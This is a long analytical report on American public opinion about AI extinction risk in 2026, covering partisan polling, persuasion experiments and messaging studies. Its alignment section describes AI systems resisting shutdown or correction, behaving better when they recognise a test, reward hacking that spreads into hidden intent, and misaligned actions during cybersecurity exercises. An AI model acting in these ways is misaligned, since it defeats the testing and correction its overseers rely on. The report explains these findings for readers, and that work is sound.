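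Trump broke the agreement a week after the resignation. On 15 September, ABC reported that he had called the warnings a "hoax" and had said that the only guardrail AI needs is a president with a high IQ. *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails* (Stan, 2026) describes posts on 19 September in which he widened the attack. He listed the "destruction" of AI among the hoaxes he blames on the radical left, and said that it had begun with an attack on data centres. A voter who trusted him could take "hoax" to mean that extinction is unlikely, or that all opposition to the industry is a Democratic trick.

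Republican politicians did not all follow Trump, so a Republican voter in mid-September could have found at least two party positions on AI risk. According to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026), more than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the broadcaster MS NOW that they took the risks seriously. "It's not a hoax," said Senator Thom Tillis, who advised anyone telling the president otherwise to look at what Anthropic and other leading companies had seen. House Speaker Mike Johnson defended Trump, saying the president was denying only that everyone would be dead in ten years. He added that the media often get "spun up" about a catastrophe before an election.

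### Did opinion split by party?

Americans on the left were more worried about AI than those on the right in several September 2026 polls, but the difference predated the resignation. The Quinnipiac University Poll had asked about concern in March, and a University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) survey measured perceived risk in the summer. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* appeared by 15 September. Later, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) covered a Politico poll, and *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) covered one by AP-NORC.

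| Poll | Answer | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, March | Very concerned about AI | 49% | 28% |
| Wisconsin, July | AI is at least somewhat risky for society | 85% | 84% |
| YouGov, by mid-September | Concerned that AI will end humanity | 61% | 44% |
| Politico, September | At least a moderate chance that AI destroys humanity | 70% | 60% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | AI is developing too fast | About 75% | About 50% |

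"Left" and "right" mean Democrats and Republicans in three of these polls, liberals and conservatives in YouGov's, and Kamala Harris voters and Trump voters in Politico's.

The table shows a gap of one point in July and 25 points at the end of September, but the two figures can't be compared directly because the questions differ. The gap depends heavily on how strong an opinion the pollster asks about. In Quinnipiac's March poll, Democrats were 21 points more likely than Republicans to be very concerned, but only 11 points more likely to be at least somewhat concerned. The Wisconsin researchers counted anyone who saw even some risk, and nearly everyone did. Democrats and Republicans may have differed all along in how strongly they held their views.

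Of these results, only YouGov's tracks the same question over time. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. That share then rose by 19 points among liberals and hardly changed among conservatives. YouGov published the figures too early for Trump's remark to have had much effect on them. Liberals may have come to associate AI with Trump and with the executives who have courted him, though the poll can't show that.

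In the Politico poll, the two sides differed more over what to do about AI than over how dangerous it is. Harris voters were 10 points more likely to see at least a moderate chance of destruction and 14 points more likely to want a pause in development (58% against 44%). Seventeen percent of Americans were almost certain that AI could wipe out humanity, with the same share on both sides. People who agree about the danger can still disagree about a pause if some of them worry more about China or trust regulators less.

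Neither party is widely trusted on AI yet, which probably limits how much its leaders' statements influence people. About four in ten adults told AP-NORC that they trusted neither party on AI, and only about half of each party's supporters thought their own side was better equipped to handle it. In April, Fox News (2026) had found voters split 51% to 46% between Democrats and Republicans on AI, a difference within the margin of error.

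Data centres could change this. In a *New York Times* and Siena College survey that Stan cites, 75% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans opposed building them to power AI. If Trump persuades his supporters that fears of extinction and objections to data centres are part of one Democratic campaign, the 28-point gap over data centres could spread to extinction risk. That would take some persuading, because nearly half of Republicans opposed data centres too.

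To find out whether Trump's remark divided people, a pollster would need to have asked the same question shortly before and after it, and compared the change among Republicans with the change among Democrats. Even then, the resignation, the executives' call for a slowdown and Trump's remark came so close together that their effects would be hard to separate. An experiment could separate them by showing Republicans either Trump's remark or Tillis's, chosen at random.

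### The same question in March and September

The Quinnipiac University Poll did repeat one question. It asked Americans whether AI will do more harm or more good in their day-to-day lives, first in April 2025, then in March 2026, and again in a poll published on 30 September.

| Answer | April 2025 | March 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More harm than good | 44% | 55% | 53% |
| More good than harm | 38% | 34% | 34% |
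| No opinion | 18% | 11% | 13% |

After a month of warnings on every network, slightly fewer people expected harm than in March, but the fall could be due to sampling error. The March poll of 1,397 adults had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If the September poll had a similar margin, the margin for the difference is the square root of 3.3² + 3.3², or about 4.7 points. The results are compatible with a true change between a fall of nearly 7 points and a rise of nearly 3.

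That is enough to rule out a large jump between the two polls. Answers to this question can shift a lot, since the share expecting harm rose by 11 points in the year before March. So after a post with more than 100 million views, the public wasn't much gloomier about AI in daily life than it had been six months earlier. Quinnipiac published no reading from early September, so the share expecting harm may have fallen over the summer before the September news pushed it back up. Equal numbers of people could also have changed their minds in opposite directions.

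The larger limitation is that Quinnipiac asked about day-to-day life, while Coxon was talking about extinction. The September poll also asked about human survival, but the March release reports no comparable question. Someone who finds a chatbot helpful at work could have decided in September that its successors might kill her and still have given Quinnipiac the same answer about day-to-day life as in March.

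## What happens when people are given the arguments

Most people who saw Jacob Coxon's post in September 2026 read a few sentences and learned where he had worked. Researchers have tried giving people more information. Some showed them headlines or short arguments, and others polled the audience at a public talk. The reported effects on people's estimates of the danger range from about one to twenty percentage points, and much of that variation comes from how the researchers measured the change.

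### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

According to the distraction hypothesis, talk of human extinction draws concern away from harms that AI is already causing. The editors of *Nature* took this view in 2023, when they urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to them, quotes them as saying that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Lennard made a similar charge against the executives who called for a slowdown in 2026.

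In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the hypothesis in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They ran the experiments in February, May and June 2024. The first and last included only Americans, and the second included equal numbers of Americans and Britons. Each participant saw either no headlines or five headlines with the opening lines of the articles. The five were all about existential risk, all about immediate risks such as bias and job losses, or all about AI's benefits. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone or political slant.

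Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various harms, how likely those harms are within ten years, and how significant they would be. The table compares people who read the existential headlines with people who read none. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted because the team tested many hypotheses. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

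| Rating | Month | Difference | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1 to 5) | February | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | June | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | February | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | June | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Immediate harm is likely (1 to 10) | May | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Immediate harm would be significant (1 to 10) | May | −0.42 | 0.051 |
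| | June | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more willing to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. Only one rating fell, in the May experiment, and the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. The same rating rose slightly in the June experiment, which was larger and asked each participant about every harm instead of one picked at random. The headlines might still slightly reduce how much present harms seem to matter, perhaps among Britons, who took part only in May.

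The significance ratings are also odd because participants rated the impact of existential harms about the same as that of immediate ones. Many people probably gave high ratings to anything that sounded bad, rather than believing that the end of humanity would matter no more than job losses or misinformation. If so, this scale is poorly suited to detecting distraction.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the study, concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true". It also notes that Hoes called existential fears "sci-fi doom" when she announced the results. This makes the finding more credible, because someone who thinks little of such fears had no obvious reason to defend them against the distraction claim.

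Critics of existential-risk talk could accept every number in the table and still object, because their complaint is partly about how editors, funders and legislators divide scarce resources. A participant can rate two dangers highly at once, but a newspaper has only one front page and a parliamentary committee has limited time. Hoes and Gilardi tested the narrower question of whether individuals worry less about present harms after reading about extinction, and the evidence suggests fairly strongly that they don't.

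### One argument at a time

Headlines mostly say that AI is dangerous without explaining why. In 2024, AI Impacts, the group behind the large surveys of researchers, tested explanations on the American public. Its *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four polls with about 570 people in total, 500 of them in the main one. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI would be to cause humanity's extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and then gave the estimate again.

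In the main poll, 20% of people raised their estimates after reading a single argument, 15% lowered them and 65% did not change them. The average rose by "about 1.3%". This almost certainly means percentage points, which would move an average of 24% to roughly 25%. A relative increase of 1.3% would raise that average by only a third of a point.

One of the eleven arguments was a dummy. It had the same introduction as the others, which presented it as a reason AI might threaten humanity, but it argued only that AI might contribute substantially to making music. Participants found it the third most compelling of the eleven. AI Impacts took this as evidence against the idea that the public can tell real arguments from irrelevant ones. Readers who discussed *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* on the forum LessWrong interpreted the result more charitably. They argued that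 the dummy is a good argument that AI will make music, and that the question didn't specify which conclusion the argument had to support.

Participants' probability estimates suggest that they were a little better at telling strong arguments from weak ones. Only two arguments raised estimates less than the dummy did, and the arguments that the organisers thought weakest were roughly the least effective. The most effective ones described familiar human processes getting out of hand, such as people misusing catastrophic tools or events moving too fast. Arguments about a new and hostile kind of agent had less effect. But there were only about 45 people per argument, so a different group of 500 participants could easily have produced a different order.

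The argument from expert opinion, which worried people make most often in public, came last. The text gave 5% as an example of the probability that experts assign to extinction, but half the participants had begun at 11% or more. A person who thinks the risk is 20% and learns that experts say 5% has a good reason to lower their estimate. So participants may have lowered their estimates because they trusted the experts, although the organisers hadn't expected the argument to have that effect.

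The answer format also affected people's estimates. Some participants typed a number, some moved a slider and others clicked a button for a range. People with sliders changed their answers more in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same spot twice. People with buttons gave much lower estimates from the start. Two of the buttons read "under 1%" and "1–5%", which may have made small answers seem normal. A poll's answer format can therefore change how afraid of extinction the public appears to be, even when nobody is given an argument.

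The largest swing in the polls came from counterarguments. The first small poll listed objections beneath each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while only seven raised them. After the organisers removed the objections, more people moved up than down. The two versions went to different people in different rounds, so the objections may not explain the whole change. The result also doesn't show that the objections were good, because seeing any objection may make a claim seem less certain. Newspaper readers usually see an argument alongside an objection, so a poll that presents only one side probably overstates how much the same argument would persuade them.

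### An hour with an advocate

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to a book talk at Harvard by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares argued for 13 minutes that advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised objections, for instance that language models may understand human values better than older designs because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

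*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who filled in anonymous polls before and after the event. Their median estimate of the probability of extinction or similar disempowerment if companies continue largely unimpeded rose from 50% to 70%.

The median's rise from 50% to 70% is mostly a product of the answer format. People chose among seven ranges, and the median is the midpoint of the range containing the middle answer. That range was 40–60% before the event and 60–80% afterwards. Moving from one to the other raises the median by 20 points, however few people changed their answers. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 went up and six went down.

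Kestin and Soares also give a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1. They obtain it by comparing two hypotheses about the 35 people who moved. On one, each of them was as likely to go down as up. On the other, the chance of going up was 29 in 35, exactly the proportion observed:

(29/35)²⁹ × (6/35)⁶ ÷ (1/2)³⁵ ≈ 3,734

In the AI Impacts poll, about 100 people moved up and 75 down, so the same calculation gives only 6 to 1. The ratio can't fall below 1, because the better hypothesis is fitted to the data after the fact. The Harvard figure is still large enough to rule out random changes in people's answers. It doesn't show whether people moved because of the arguments or because they liked the speaker, or whether the arguments are right.

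People who said they had known little about the subject changed most.

| Prior familiarity | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

This is roughly what we would expect if the arguments themselves changed people's minds. Someone who has already heard an argument gains no evidence from hearing it again, whereas a newcomer may gain a lot. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts were better able to engage with the objections, but only two experts moved, which is too few to need an explanation. The question on familiarity is also flawed, because people answered it only after the event. Someone whose view had just changed may have concluded that they couldn't have known much beforehand, which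 would produce some of the same pattern.

The newcomers also became more confident in their answers, by an average of 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience. Kestin and Soares interpret this as a sign that people had really changed their beliefs. But it is a mixed sign at best, because newcomers who have spent an hour listening to one side's most practised advocate should wonder what a practised opponent would have said.

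### The reasons people give for disagreeing

In 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found that year that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. It then asked a new sample of 1,101 Americans whether they agreed and why. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts the explanations of the 342 people who disagreed into themes, with some explanations eligible for more than one.

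| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will stay in control of it | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of such harm | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

The most common objection was to how AI was ranked against other dangers, rather than to the claim that it is dangerous. Many people were offended by the comparison with nuclear war, and others said climate change was more urgent. Some of them might well support action on AI if they weren't asked to rank it beside nuclear war. The younger half of the group gave this kind of reason more often than the older half (43% to 28%).

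People who said that AI isn't a threat yet usually thought no further argument was needed. One observed that Siri still couldn't take dictation reliably. The statement's signatories were talking about future systems, so this reply doesn't address their claim unless one adds that there will be plenty of time to act later. Some who trusted humans to keep control argued that a machine does only what its programmers tell it, and one asked why nobody could simply switch the computer off. Researchers who worry about loss of control have answers to these points, and Rethink Priorities suggests testing whether the answers change anyone's mind.

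Only about ten of the 342 mentioned science fiction, far fewer than one would expect if people disbelieved the warning mainly because it resembled a film. None of the themes concerns the motives or employers of the people who signed the statement. People who reject warnings of extinction appear to do so because of the content and hardly consider cues.

That conclusion depends on people knowing why they believe things. Rethink Priorities cautions that the explanations may be rationalisations. Someone may dismiss a warning because it sounds like *The Terminator* or because nobody they know takes it seriously, then give a more respectable reason about climate change on a questionnaire. People may also have several reasons, each enough on its own, so rebutting the one they wrote down wouldn't change their opinion. An experiment can get around both problems. If randomly chosen people read a good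 explanation of why switching off a rogue system might be hard, and end up no more worried than people who didn't read it, then their belief that it could be switched off wasn't their real reason for not worrying.

### Persuading people and getting them to act

Campaigners want more than agreement. Wiblin (2026) writes in *Feel powerless about AI risk?* that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but don't yet consider the issue extremely important. People can believe a warning and still not act because other problems come first, they can't think of anything useful to do, or they expect somebody else to deal with it.

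In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which messages would move people to sign a petition or contact a representative. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. This technique, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose between messages, whereas ordinary rating scales let them rate every message highly.

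Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk did worst. Trippenbach and colleagues write in their summary that existential risk was the weakest theme "across all demographics", which slightly overstates their results. It was the worst or second worst in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Forced choices rank messages against each other but don't measure whether any of them moves people to act. Suppose a woman would march in the street over extinction, and a little more readily over jobs. She picks jobs whenever the two appear together, so extinction gets a low score even though the message worked on her. A man who would never sign anything also has to pick a winner each time. The test therefore can't show that messages about extinction fail or that messages about jobs succeed. In the team's focus groups,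 people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected them with politics, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility.

Trippenbach and colleagues propose three psychological reasons for the ranking. People push away reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. All three have support from other fields. In climate research, for example, Sinclair et al. (2025) found in *Behavioral Interventions Motivate Action to Address Climate Change* that combined approaches, such as asking people to imagine a future involving themselves or those close to them, worked best. But Trippenbach and colleagues concede that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of the three affects how people respond to warnings about AI. After an hour on their own possible extinction, most of the Harvard audience were at least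 as worried as before, although they had chosen to attend.

A British trial came closer to measuring action. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology entrepreneur, describes the March 2026 experiment, in which the research group Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different AI harms. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, but that figure combines all the groups, so it doesn't show which harm led people to sign.

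Arguments about extinction came last in both the American and British studies, and this result is more believable because the studies used different methods. The results differ more on which arguments work best. Arguments about jobs ranked first in the American study, which didn't include the environment among its six themes, but did only moderately well in the British one.

The essay also compares the largest protest by PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction, with a small-town petition in Pennsylvania. About 300 people joined the protest in London in February 2026, while more than 1,800 signed the petition and stopped a data centre. The two figures are not directly comparable, because signing a petition takes far less time than joining a march. The petitioners also had a particular building to oppose and a local authority that could refuse it. Extinction may mobilise people poorly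 partly because campaigners have rarely been able to offer them such a definite way to act.

Campaigners can talk about both present harms and future risks, and Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends an order for doing so. The firm held focus groups in July and August 2026 with conservative and liberal men and women, who registered their reactions to messages about AI risk. The most successful story began with jobs, data centres, privacy and harm to children, moved on to the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face, and ended with catastrophe. Starting with harms that people already recognise prepares them for a claim they would otherwise find remote. However, liking a message when they hear it doesn't mean people will believe it a month later, much less act on it.

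Mobilising people well doesn't make a message more accurate. Campaigners who choose which harms to publicise by how strongly people react may teach the public that the most upsetting risks are the most probable. It would also be a mistake to conclude that extinction is unlikely because messages about it mobilise people poorly, since audiences' reactions don't show what AI systems will do.

### Why the results differ so much

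The people in these studies started with very different views of the risk. The Harvard audience had chosen to attend an event about a book with "everyone dies" in its title, and 57% of them already put the risk at 40% or more. They may have been unusually open to the argument, or may have had little room left to raise their estimates. Their average rise of 6 points is therefore a poor guide to how the same event would affect people who would never have attended. The result could also be skewed if some of the 40 people who answered only the first poll left early because they were unimpressed.

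Exposure to the arguments ranged from five headlines to an hour of discussion, and the hour of discussion came with the larger change in belief. The "Doomsday" packet in the experiment by Hou and colleagues, which ran seven or eight pages, also shifted opinions of AI's effect on society. But nobody randomly assigned people to shorter or longer exposures, so the effect of length can't be separated from the effects of other differences between the studies.

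Some of the shift in people's answers may be politeness. Psychologists call this a demand effect, in which participants work out which answer the researcher hopes for and give it. The risk was greatest at Harvard, where people answered the same questions twice in one evening, with the man who wanted to convince them still in the room. Anonymity helps, but participants can still tell which answer is wanted. Hoes and Gilardi reduced the problem by comparing people who had read different things, though someone who has just read five headlines about AI catastrophe can still guess the study's purpose.

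Asking people directly whether they have changed their minds is a less reliable way to measure persuasion. *We've automated x-risk-pilling people* discusses the scores users gave a chatbot that argues for taking AI risk seriously. Some users gave it 0 out of 10 because they were already convinced, while a couple of AI safety researchers gave it good marks although they presumably had no doubts to overcome. A commenter told the chatbot's makers that even a 10 doesn't show that anybody was persuaded or will act differently. They accepted the point but stayed optimistic because the top of the scale is labelled "completely changed my mind".

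Without a control group, a researcher can't separate the effect of an argument from the effect of answering the same question twice. Kestin and Soares had no control group. AI Impacts had only a dummy argument about music, which was a clever substitute, but its roughly 45 readers were too few to provide a precise baseline.

All these researchers also measured beliefs straight away, so their results don't show whether the effects last. One experiment suggests they might. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* describes how people who worked under an algorithmic boss read expert commentary on AI's effects on society. When the researchers asked them days later, their opinions on the use of AI in government had shifted significantly, even where the commentary contradicted what they had believed. It is not known whether a warning about extinction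 would have as lasting an effect.

The public has also changed since the earlier experiments. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported that most Americans had this fear by mid-September 2026. Hoes and Gilardi were trying to induce the same fear with headlines in 2024. Arguments that were new to most participants then may now be familiar, and the Harvard results suggest that familiar arguments have less effect.

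### Comparing arguments with cues

These studies show that the content of an argument can change people's beliefs, usually by a little. They don't show whether content changes beliefs more than cues do, because people nearly always got the two together. The Harvard audience, for example, heard the arguments from a confident author at a famous university, among neighbours who mostly agreed.

To separate the effect of an argument from the effect of who makes it, researchers would have to vary the two independently while keeping the claim the same, for example that a company will lose control of an AI system within twenty years. Participants would read either a strong or a weak argument for the claim, attributed to either an eminent or an obscure source, and a control group would read nothing. This is essentially the design of the Missouri experiment on exam reform. For AI, specialists on both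 sides of the dispute would have to judge which arguments are strong. If the researchers instead chose the arguments that persuaded people in a trial run, they would be assuming that stronger arguments are more persuasive, which is what the experiment is meant to test.

The study would also have to be large. A common rule of thumb for the number of people needed in each group is

n ≈ 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference to be detected)²

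The standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread. If it is 25 percentage points, which is plausible for estimates of extinction risk, detecting a difference of 1.3 points takes about 5,900 people per group, and detecting a difference of 6 points takes about 280. The researchers would then need to ask participants again some weeks later. They would also need to include a task that takes effort, such as writing to a representative, to measure action separately from belief.

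Even then, the answer would depend on which arguments and speakers the researchers chose. The source would seem to matter a lot if they compared a Nobel laureate with a schoolchild, and not at all if they compared two professors. The fairest solution is to draw both the arguments and the speakers from real news coverage, so that they vary as much as they do for ordinary readers.

No published experiment on AI risk appears to meet these conditions. Brodeur and colleagues came closest, but their two messages reached opposite conclusions about AI's environmental effects, so they differed much more than a good and a bad argument for the same conclusion would. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) describes an experiment that kept persuasive texts on public policy the same and changed only what readers were told about who wrote them. The label made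 the texts no less persuasive. But each text cited two expert sources and quoted an expert, so readers who ignored the label could still have been relying on the experts' credentials.

*Just the Facts* (2026) describes an experiment in which people discussed their belief in conspiracy theories with an AI system. Those who became less convinced overwhelmingly said that the system's facts, evidence and logic had persuaded them, and far fewer mentioned its expertise or trustworthiness. Those who didn't change their minds complained of thin evidence, but also of a lack of trustworthiness and objectivity. People's trust in AI also made some difference to how much their beliefs changed. The explanations participants gave are again stated reasons, with the weakness that Rethink Priorities pointed out. They are at least compatible with the idea that people check the source mainly to decide whether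 to listen, and then respond to what it tells them.

A study design from climate change research would transfer well to AI risk. In *More than scientists*, Hine, Phillips and colleagues had 581 American adults each watch six short videos, drawn at random from a website, and studied how features of the message and the messenger affected viewers' motivation to act. Because each viewer saw several combinations of features, the team could estimate the influence of many features at once. A version about AI could use real clips of executives, former employees, academics and campaigners, with some explaining how control might fail or why it won't, and others only giving a number.

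## What the public comes to believe about alignment

The experiments on headlines and arguments measured how worried people became about AI, but seldom what they thought would go wrong. Of two people who both see a 20% chance of catastrophe, one may imagine a terrorist using a chatbot and the other a computer that comes to life and turns on its makers, though neither is quite what alignment researchers are warning about.

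### The claim in plain steps

Researchers who worry about alignment disagree about a good deal, but most of them would accept something like this:

1. Developers don't write a modern AI system's behaviour line by line. They train the system, which means scoring what it does and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common.
2. The score only approximates what the developers want. A customer-service system that earns a point for every closed complaint may learn to close complaints without solving them.
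3. The system may therefore end up pursuing a goal its developers didn't intend. "Pursuing a goal" means choosing actions that tend to produce a certain result, as a chess program does when it chooses moves that lead to checkmate. This requires neither consciousness nor malice.
4. Correction or shutdown would get in the way of many goals, so a capable system may act to prevent it.
5. Developers may not notice the problem in time, because a system that recognises a test may behave better during the test than afterwards.

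The first two steps describe a familiar engineering problem. Some sceptics reject the third because they doubt that language models have goals in any useful sense. The fourth is also contested because much of the evidence for it comes from artificial tests. To conclude that these steps lead to human extinction, one must also believe that AI systems will become far more capable and that nobody will catch the failure in time.

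One documented problem with testing is that a model may suspect it is being tested. Developers often publish a system card, a report on a new model's abilities and safety tests. In its *System Card* (2025) for the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the company's explanation that the model had often written, in all three test scenarios, that it seemed to be in a test. Anthropic therefore did not trust the results to show what the model would do in a real situation.

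Misaligned behaviour can also be undramatic, as when a model does something seriously wrong while working hard on its assigned task. In September 2026, Anthropic reviewed several incidents during cybersecurity exercises and called its models' actions misaligned. But it also reported that the models had kept trying to solve the exercises, had sometimes tried to stop, and had never tried to hide what they did.

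### Three simpler stories

One popular version of the claim that AI could be misaligned is that a machine becomes sentient. Karl Bode summarised Jacob Coxon's fear this way, as software that has "gone sentient". Another version is that the machine hates us, or at least plots against us. In the headline of *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, IBTimes UK reported that an AI had been "hiding dangerous intent 70% of the time". Only in the body of the article did it explain that this was an experimental model from a study of how cheating on coding tasks can spread to other kinds of misbehaviour.

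Researchers' own vocabulary makes these two versions easy to believe. Anthropic, for example, says that in one kind of misalignment a model "pursues its own motivation against a user's instructions". A specialist may read "motivation" as shorthand for a pattern in the model's behaviour, but most people use the word only for creatures with feelings.

In the third version, AI is just a tool, and the danger comes from bad people who use it. This is partly right, because misuse is a real risk and may turn out to be a greater one than misalignment. But people are wrong to conclude from this that a system in well-meaning hands must be safe.

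### What people know

The polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter limits on advanced AI. In *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), respondents said whether AI already had each of 16 abilities, would get it within a certain number of years, or never would. Most knew that AI can recommend films and can't feel genuine emotions. Just under half correctly said that it can already deceive humans, and fewer correctly said that it can act to prevent its own shutdown.

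These two results are weaker evidence of ignorance than they seem. A person who answered that AI would learn to deceive people within two or three years got the question wrong, but understands the danger better than someone who answered "never". The word "can" in the question about resisting shutdown is also ambiguous. Models have resisted shutdown in constructed tests, but a respondent who thought the question was about products on sale could sensibly have said no.

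Bryson Gillette divided respondents by score. The table shows how many in each group considered something a good reason to develop advanced AI or a good reason not to.

| | High score | Middle score | Low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of respondents | 24% | 61% | 15% |
| AI becoming impossible to control is a good reason not to develop superhuman AI | 77% | 66% | 52% |
| Possible human extinction is a good reason not to | 79% | 65% | 48% |
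| Curing diseases is a good reason to develop expert-level AI | 91% | 83% | 68% |

People who knew more were more worried, which counts against the idea that fear of AI comes from ignorance. But the test itself creates part of this pattern. Someone who believes that AI can already deceive people and resist shutdown scores two points for it, and will naturally also think that control is a problem. Low scorers were also less impressed by nearly everything, including cures for diseases, so many of them may not have had firm opinions.

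People's ratings of their own knowledge did not predict their scores well. Most high scorers described their knowledge as basic or working. Those who called theirs advanced or expert had opinions closer to the low scorers' opinions, and 46% of them supported unrestricted development of AI, compared with 39% of low scorers.

### What people fear depends on the question

Polls on extinction produce very different numbers depending on how the question is worded, and headlines seldom include the wording. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters, conducted just before the summer. The table compares two of its results with those of other polls.

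| Poll | What people agreed with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | They are very or somewhat concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% |
| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | "Potential extinction of humanity" is a good reason not to develop superhuman AI | 66% |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
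| The Argument, May–June 2026 | AI is one of their two most important issues | 6% |

Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were about something that "could potentially" happen. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 2% can still be concerned about it, just as people worry about house fires they don't expect to have. Only 38% were very concerned. The Argument asked whether extinction was likely, which most people would take to mean a chance of at least 50%. So the gap between 73% and 27% doesn't necessarily mean that respondents were confused or that opinion changed sharply over the summer.

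Bryson Gillette's respondents had just read a description of superhuman AI, which said that many researchers expected it within months or even weeks of expert-level AI and that critics warned of "extreme risks". Reading this may have made them more worried. But the answer scale may have lowered the measured concern. It ran from "very good reason not to develop" to "very bad", and someone in a hurry could have ticked "very bad" because extinction is very bad. That might explain why 23% of adults rated the end of humanity as a bad reason not to develop the technology.

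People also give different answers when a survey lists extinction alongside other harms. At the end of 2025, YouGov surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans for Anthropic (2026), asking about 20 possible harms. Job loss worried the most people (64%), followed by dependence on AI for thinking (56%). Crime, surveillance and terrorism worried more people than AI acting on its own did.

Quinnipiac found a similar order. When asked which concerned them more, 52% of Americans picked people using AI to harm humanity and 33% picked autonomous AI agents doing so. Since 73% were concerned about human survival, at least 40% had that concern but didn't pick autonomous agents. Many of them probably have weapons or terrorists in mind, so the 73% doesn't measure how many people accept the alignment researchers' argument. The 52% don't necessarily reject that argument either, because the question had no option for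 people who fear both equally.

The Argument's headline adds confusion by changing "likely" to "could" and by treating voters who left AI out of their top two issues as not caring, when a voter who puts prices first and healthcare second may well rank AI third. Still, if 27% of voters think extinction is likely and 25% think so without ranking AI in their top two, only about 2% both think so and rank it there. That is about 7% of those who expect extinction, hardly more than the 6% of all voters who rank AI in their top two. Rounding makes the 7% imprecise, but believing that AI will probably kill everyone seems to have had little effect on what people wanted politicians to work on.

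Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's political data, thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see effects in their own lives. Some respondents may also have ticked "likely" to express dislike of AI rather than a considered forecast. The poll predates Coxon's resignation, so AI may have risen in the rankings since.

### Different expectations of what AI will be able to do

Some people may dismiss warnings about controlling AI because they expect it to stay fairly limited, not because they misunderstand the warnings. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers of 10,980 American adults with those of 1,334 Anthropic employees in August 2026. The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do, but 91% of the employees and 39% of the public expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the employees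 thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

Among both employees and other workers, people who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in both groups. The two groups seem to disagree much more about how capable AI will become than about what the consequences would be.

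If that also holds for alignment, which the survey didn't cover, telling people that a machine can be dangerous without malice may not change many minds. Someone who expects the AI of 2030 to do a quarter of an office job has little reason to fear that it will escape control. However, the employees aren't neutral judges, because people who expect a lot from AI are more likely to join an AI company. Their jobs may also include more programming, which AI does well, so "my current work" means something different in the two groups.

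### A blackmail test in the news

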